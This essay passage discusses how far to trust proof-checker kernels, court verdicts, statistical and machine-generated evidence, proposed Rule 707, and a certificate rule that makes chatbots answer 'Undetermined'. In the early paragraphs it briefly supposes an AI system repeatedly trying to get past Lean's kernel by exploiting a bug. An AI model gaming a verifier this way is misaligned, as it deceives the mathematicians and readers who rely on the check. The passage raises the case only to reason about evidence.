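Someone who read in June 2026 that Lean's kernel had accepted a proof might have believed the theorem for that reason, without knowing about the Collatz bug, which may already have been in the kernel. A fallibilist would say that the belief was justified if they had good reason to trust the kernel at the time, even though the bug was later discovered.

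A reader who learns of the bug has a possible undercutting defeater, and how much it matters depends on whether the proof could have exploited the bug. It hardly affects a proof that a mathematician wrote in the usual way, because such proofs could not trigger the bug. It matters much more if the proof came from an AI system that had made many attempts to get past the kernel and nobody had read the code. In that case the reader should suspend belief until somebody checks the proof again.

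Fortunately, a Lean proof is easy to recheck. When Fauquembergue's calculation turned out to be faulty, somebody had to redo it, but anyone can run a Lean proof file through the corrected kernel and an up-to-date version of nanoda. Kiota takes about 37 minutes to check all of Mathlib. If the proof passes, the new check justifies the reader in believing the theorem again. If it fails, the theorem may still be true, just as the Collatz conjecture stayed open when its disproof failed.

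Developers will probably find more bugs, and some people conclude that Lean's acceptance means little. In the Xena Project post on OpenAI's 722 papers, Buzzard treats both this view and the opposite one, that a paper with Lean code must be correct, as too simple. Three of those papers, none with Lean code, were later retracted because of a sign error, so ordinary checking failed too.

Expecting more bugs is a reason to trust any single kernel slightly less and to use several for important results, but not to give up every belief that depends on one. Finding and fixing bugs can strengthen the case for a checker if people keep looking hard. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious bug remains. If a search that would find it 10% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to 47%. If AI systems improve the search so that it would find the bug 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance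 to 9%.

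## What an authoritative verdict settles

Anyone can check a Lean proof again with another kernel, and a bug discovered years later can reopen the question of whether the proof is valid. Courts and referees can't leave questions open in this way, because people need to know who owes the money and who won the match. They issue verdicts, which change what people may do. Once a court has ruled on where a boundary runs and the time for appeals has passed, neither neighbour may bring the same dispute again. If a surveyor measures the boundary more accurately the following year, the neighbours have a better-founded belief, but usually no right to move the fence.

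### The scorer and the score

On 2 June 2010 the Detroit pitcher Armando Galarraga had retired 26 Cleveland batters in a row. One more would have given him a perfect game, which major-league pitchers had achieved only 20 times. The umpire, Jim Joyce, ruled that the next batter had reached first base safely. Video showed that the batter was out, and Joyce admitted his mistake that evening, but the league let the ruling stand, so Galarraga has no perfect game in the record book.

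The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained such rulings in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a game whose players keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule, and who later appoint a scorer with the final word. Hart argued that the scoring rule stays the same and that the scorer has a duty to apply it and can get it wrong, so the score is not whatever the scorer says it is. The only change is that the players' own counts no longer have any official effect.

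Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the scorer decides. In that game the scorer can't make a mistake, and a player who announces the score can only be predicting the ruling. An ordinary game can continue despite some honest errors by its scorer. But if the scorer regularly ignores the scoring rule, the players must either stop accepting the rulings or admit that they are now playing scorer's discretion. Hart was arguing against the theory that the law is simply what the courts say it is.

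Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court made a famous joke about this in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about when federal courts may review state court convictions. He suspected that a higher court, if there were one, would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals. He wrote of the justices that "we are infallible only because we are final". Taken literally, this is the mistake Hart warned against. No higher court can correct the Supreme Court, but it can be wrong, and it has overruled its own earlier decisions.

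### When a verdict is also evidence

A verdict binds people because the right body issued it. It gives them a reason to believe its conclusion only if the body would probably have ruled differently had the facts been different. If a judge secretly decided cases by tossing a coin, the parties would have to obey the rulings until somebody found out, but the rulings would not be evidence about the facts.

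The odds rule applies to verdicts as well as checkers. Suppose that 90% of defendants who go to trial are guilty, and that a court convicts 80% of the guilty and 2% of the innocent. Out of 1,000 defendants, it convicts 720 guilty people and two innocent ones, so 99.7% of its convictions are right. It acquits 180 guilty people and 98 innocent ones, so about 65% of the people it acquits are guilty. Both verdicts are equally final, but only a conviction is strong evidence of what happened. Criminal courts accept this imbalance to protect the innocent. An acquittal means that the prosecution did not meet a demanding standard and that the state may not punish the defendant, even if people still believe the defendant is guilty.

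Hearing objections makes a verdict better evidence, because the side that stands to lose has every reason to look for mistakes. A working way to correct errors also makes it better evidence. If a conviction has survived an appeal that could have exposed an error, that is further evidence that it is correct, but the fact that a conviction still stands adds no evidence when no appeal was possible.

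### Verdicts on statistics alone

In most civil cases, a claimant wins by showing that a claim is more likely true than not. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers sue one spectator, and the only evidence against him is those two numbers. They make it 50.1% likely that he didn't pay, yet hardly anyone thinks he should lose. By the same reasoning, the organisers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. A higher probability doesn't remove the difficulty, just as longer odds don't let someone know that her lottery ticket has lost.

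One real case of this kind is *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which a Massachusetts driver said that a bus had forced her off the road at night. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company was licensed to run a bus route on that street. The court ruled that this was not enough to show that the bus was the company's. Lawyers later turned the case into the "blue bus" problem, in which one company owns, say, 80% of the buses in town.

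In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a case in which a cab causes an accident in a town where Red Cab owns six of the ten cabs. She argued that a verdict against Red Cab needs *individualised* evidence, meaning evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness reports a red cab, the cab's colour helps explain the report. The accident doesn't explain how many cabs Red Cab owns, so a court that relied on that number and reached the right verdict would be right by luck.

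David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), trace the problem to a lack of sensitivity, since the court would have blamed Red Cab even if the cab had been green. But they don't think courts should care about sensitivity or knowledge for its own sake, because that would mean accepting more wrong verdicts for a philosophical ideal. They appeal to incentives instead. If spectators know that a court will decide by attendance figures, buying a ticket does almost nothing to protect them, because one person's choice changes the figures by only one in a thousand.

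The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that statistical and individual evidence differ much less than they seem to. Courts trust eyewitnesses because people in their position are usually right, which is also a statistic. Schauer is right that a court will make more mistakes if it accepts a witness who is correct 70% of the time but refuses a 95% statistic. But the two kinds of evidence still differ, because the witness would probably have reported a green cab if the cab had been green, whereas the statistic would have been the same. This also explains why courts can rely on DNA. A laboratory expresses the strength of a match as a probability, but the result would almost certainly have been different if somebody else had left the sample.

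The incentive argument is weaker when nobody could have foreseen the statistic, because the statistic could not then have influenced anyone's actions. Thomson's argument still applies in those cases, and it also applies to a program that reports a 95% chance of guilt only because 95% of similar defendants were guilty.

### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts already test the reliability of human experts. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. If the expert used an AI system, the court examines that too. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule does not clearly cover a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition program and has no idea how it works. No rule squarely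 prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator, according to an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standards for expert testimony to machine output that a party presents without an expert. It is not in force, and its prospects look poor. The public could comment on a first version from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that prosecutors were already using such evidence. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

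On 7 May 2026 Judge Jesse Furman's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules redrafted proposed Rule 707 but did not recommend action on it. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent the rule back for further study in June. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), published on 14 August, lists only evidence rules 104 and 902. The advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules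 project.

The May draft is still a useful attempt to say when a court should admit a machine's output as evidence. A party would have to give notice and would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could suffice, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence, but an expert could overcome that objection by describing the training and showing that the process rarely errs.

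Under the draft, reliability is therefore a reason to admit evidence, provided the other side gets a fair chance to challenge it. The main worry is that nobody can cross-examine a program. The note suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Admission would settle very little, because it only lets the jury consider the output.

Bellin would treat AI statements as hearsay. Witnesses generally may not repeat what another person told them outside court, and he would extend this rule to what an AI system told them, with exceptions for evidence that deserves admission. Furman's report considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination. That objection isn't decisive, because courts already admit some hearsay without cross-examination, including routine business records, when there are other reasons to trust it.

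### Assertion, denial and "Undetermined"

A chatbot can give millions of people its opinion on a politician's guilt without the court rules that limit what a jury may hear. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes that in such high-stakes matters, a machine may assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise, it must answer "Undetermined". This kind of certificate is broader than a pair of factors because it may include official findings, which people have to trust.

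A certificate licenses an answer only if it passes the required checks, applies to the case in question and settles one side under declared rules. This gives three statuses:

- **Licensed assertion:** an adequate certificate supports the claim and none supports its denial.
- **Licensed denial:** an adequate certificate supports the denial and none supports the claim.
- **Undetermined:** adequate certificates support neither side, or both.

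These statuses describe what the machine is entitled to output. An undetermined claim is still true or false, and the output must include the reason the machine can't answer, such as missing records or conflicting evidence.

In Jülich's example, citizens ask a fictional chatbot, Tooth Social, whether a cabinet secretary named Brat Fable engaged in serious corruption when he leased out public oil reserves. The declared standard requires several conditions to all hold.

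| Condition | Before a congressional report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Fable held office and awarded the leases | Shown by official records | Shown by official records |
| He received the payments | Records incomplete | Shown by transfer records |
| The lease terms were below market value | Too little evidence | Shown by valuations |
| The payments were worth at least $500,000 | Between $300,000 and $800,000 | Between $760,000 and $840,000 |
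| He gave the terms in return for the payments | No official finding | Found by the committee |
| **Answer** | **Undetermined** | **Licensed assertion** |

A citizen can accept every finding in the last column and still ask who set the threshold at $500,000, and why. Nobody can answer those questions with a proof or a measurement. Jülich leaves the threshold to public institutions, which have to defend it. If the threshold were $800,000, the same records would not settle whether the payments were large enough, and at $1 million they would show that these payments fall short, even though Fable had done the same things.

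Denying the general charge is harder than asserting it, because one proven exchange is enough to establish the charge, while a denial has to rule out every act and payment that could have met the standard. Jülich therefore suggests that systems also assess specific allegations, which name a particular act and payment. A system can deny such an allegation by disproving one necessary condition.

### The design lemma

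Jülich's *design lemma* shows what it would take to build a system that never answers "Undetermined". A system is *binary-total* if it answers yes or no in every case within its declared scope, and *certificate-sound* if an adequate certificate always establishes its answer.

1. Give a system with both properties any case in its scope. It stops within its time and computing limits and answers yes or no.
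2. Its record of the case contains a certificate that proves or refutes the claim.
3. The record is finite and its items can all be checked, so a search will find that certificate.
4. The system therefore supplies a method for settling every case in its scope, with a checkable reason each time.

No system can have both properties unless such a method exists within those limits. One exists for deciding whether a whole number between 2 and a million is prime, since a program can show either a divisor or a complete list of failed divisions. There is no reason to expect one for questions about political scandals. Without one, developers who insist on a yes or no must issue some answers without certificates, treat a lack of proof as a no, or quietly exclude the hard cases.

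The lemma follows almost directly from its definitions, and Jülich emphasizes the choice it forces more than the proof. He uses the Fable case only to illustrate the three statuses. A committee's finding can justify an assertion under the declared standard and still be wrong, whereas the lemma requires certificates that establish or refute the claim.

### Reliability and the cost of abstaining

A reliabilist may object that the certificate is unnecessary. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time about corruption, people may be justified in believing it even when it gives no grounds. Jülich doesn't deny that reliability can support belief, but he objects that an error rate gives the person accused, or a doubtful citizen, nothing specific to challenge. Journalists who make a false accusation can face a lawsuit or lose their reputation, but often nobody is clearly answerable for what a chatbot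 says. Many people who hear the accusation will never see a correction.

This is a good argument about who may speak with authority in public, but a weaker one about what people may believe. The rule can also withhold many correct answers. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 980 right. Under the certificate rule, it answers only 300 and gets 297 right. The rule has prevented 17 wrong answers and withheld 683 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 40 times as much harm as a missing right one. That is plausible for public accusations of crime, but much less plausible for urgent medical questions, where a missing answer can also lead to death.

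Certificates don't guarantee truth either. Jülich admits that if one side's political allies controlled the congressional committee, its finding might still meet the declared standard. The certificate would show citizens that the answer rests on that finding, but they would have to discover the bias themselves.

"Undetermined" also leaves open what anyone should do. Jülich mentions a benefits office that must decide a claim by a legal deadline while its system can't answer. The office needs a default, such as paying until somebody shows the claim is invalid. Courts solve this problem with the burden of proof, under which the side that has to prove its case loses if it doesn't. Without a similar rule, abstention can harm the people with the poorest records, who may get "Undetermined" most often and wait longest. In a case like Fable's, an answer that stays undetermined for years may make the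 person look guilty. Jülich wants institutions to track who receives these answers and to offer quick human review. They should also publish what the system excludes, because a developer could reduce the number of undetermined answers by declaring the hard questions out of scope.

### Two verdicts on mathematics

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

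The experts could add little to the kernel's check that each step follows. Their judgement matters more on whether the theorem states the problem it is named after. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the problem asks for a theory that satisfies recognised axioms for quantum fields. A theory whose particles never interact can satisfy such axioms, so Jaffe and Witten also require agreement with what physicists already know about Yang–Mills theory at very short distances. People who know the physics have to judge whether the formal statement captures these requirements. Five experts who discuss the question together are likely to notice a mismatch that a programmer would miss, though they do not amount to five independent checks.

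In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit, which no kernel checks. The objection is no reason to doubt the theorem, but credit matters to the people who did that work.

The committee's acceptance does not win anyone the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for the problem. The prize also requires a proof of the *mass gap*, meaning that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed positive amount of energy. This was still unproven in late November.

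The Riemann hypothesis is in the opposite position, because the whole problem is solved but the Institute has yet to rule. Under its rules, revised in 2018, a solution must appear in a suitable refereed publication, two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the result. Once these conditions are met, the Institute's scientific advisory board considers whether to appoint a special committee to examine the solution. The directors make the final decision.

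Even if a journal had published a full account of Alpöge's proof on the day he released the code, the Institute could not have considered it before late November 2028. If nobody ever publishes one, the Institute may never award the prize, but that would not make the hypothesis any less true.

The waiting period can add a little to the evidence from the machine checks. Suppose a cautious reader sees a 0.5% chance that the formal statement doesn't express the Riemann hypothesis, and a 90% chance that two years of use by other mathematicians would expose such a mismatch. If none turns up, the chance of a mismatch falls to about 0.05%. But the Institute's verdict would mostly concern credit. The rules direct it to consider whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others had already published, and allow it to share the prize with them. For this proof, it would also have to decide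 how to credit work that a mathematician did with a language model.

Experts can accept a proof years before an official verdict, as they did with the proof that won the only Millennium Prize the Institute had awarded before 2026. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians worked through it and published detailed accounts, and by 2006 experts generally accepted it. The Institute awarded him the prize in 2010. He refused it, saying that Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had built on, deserved as much credit as he did.
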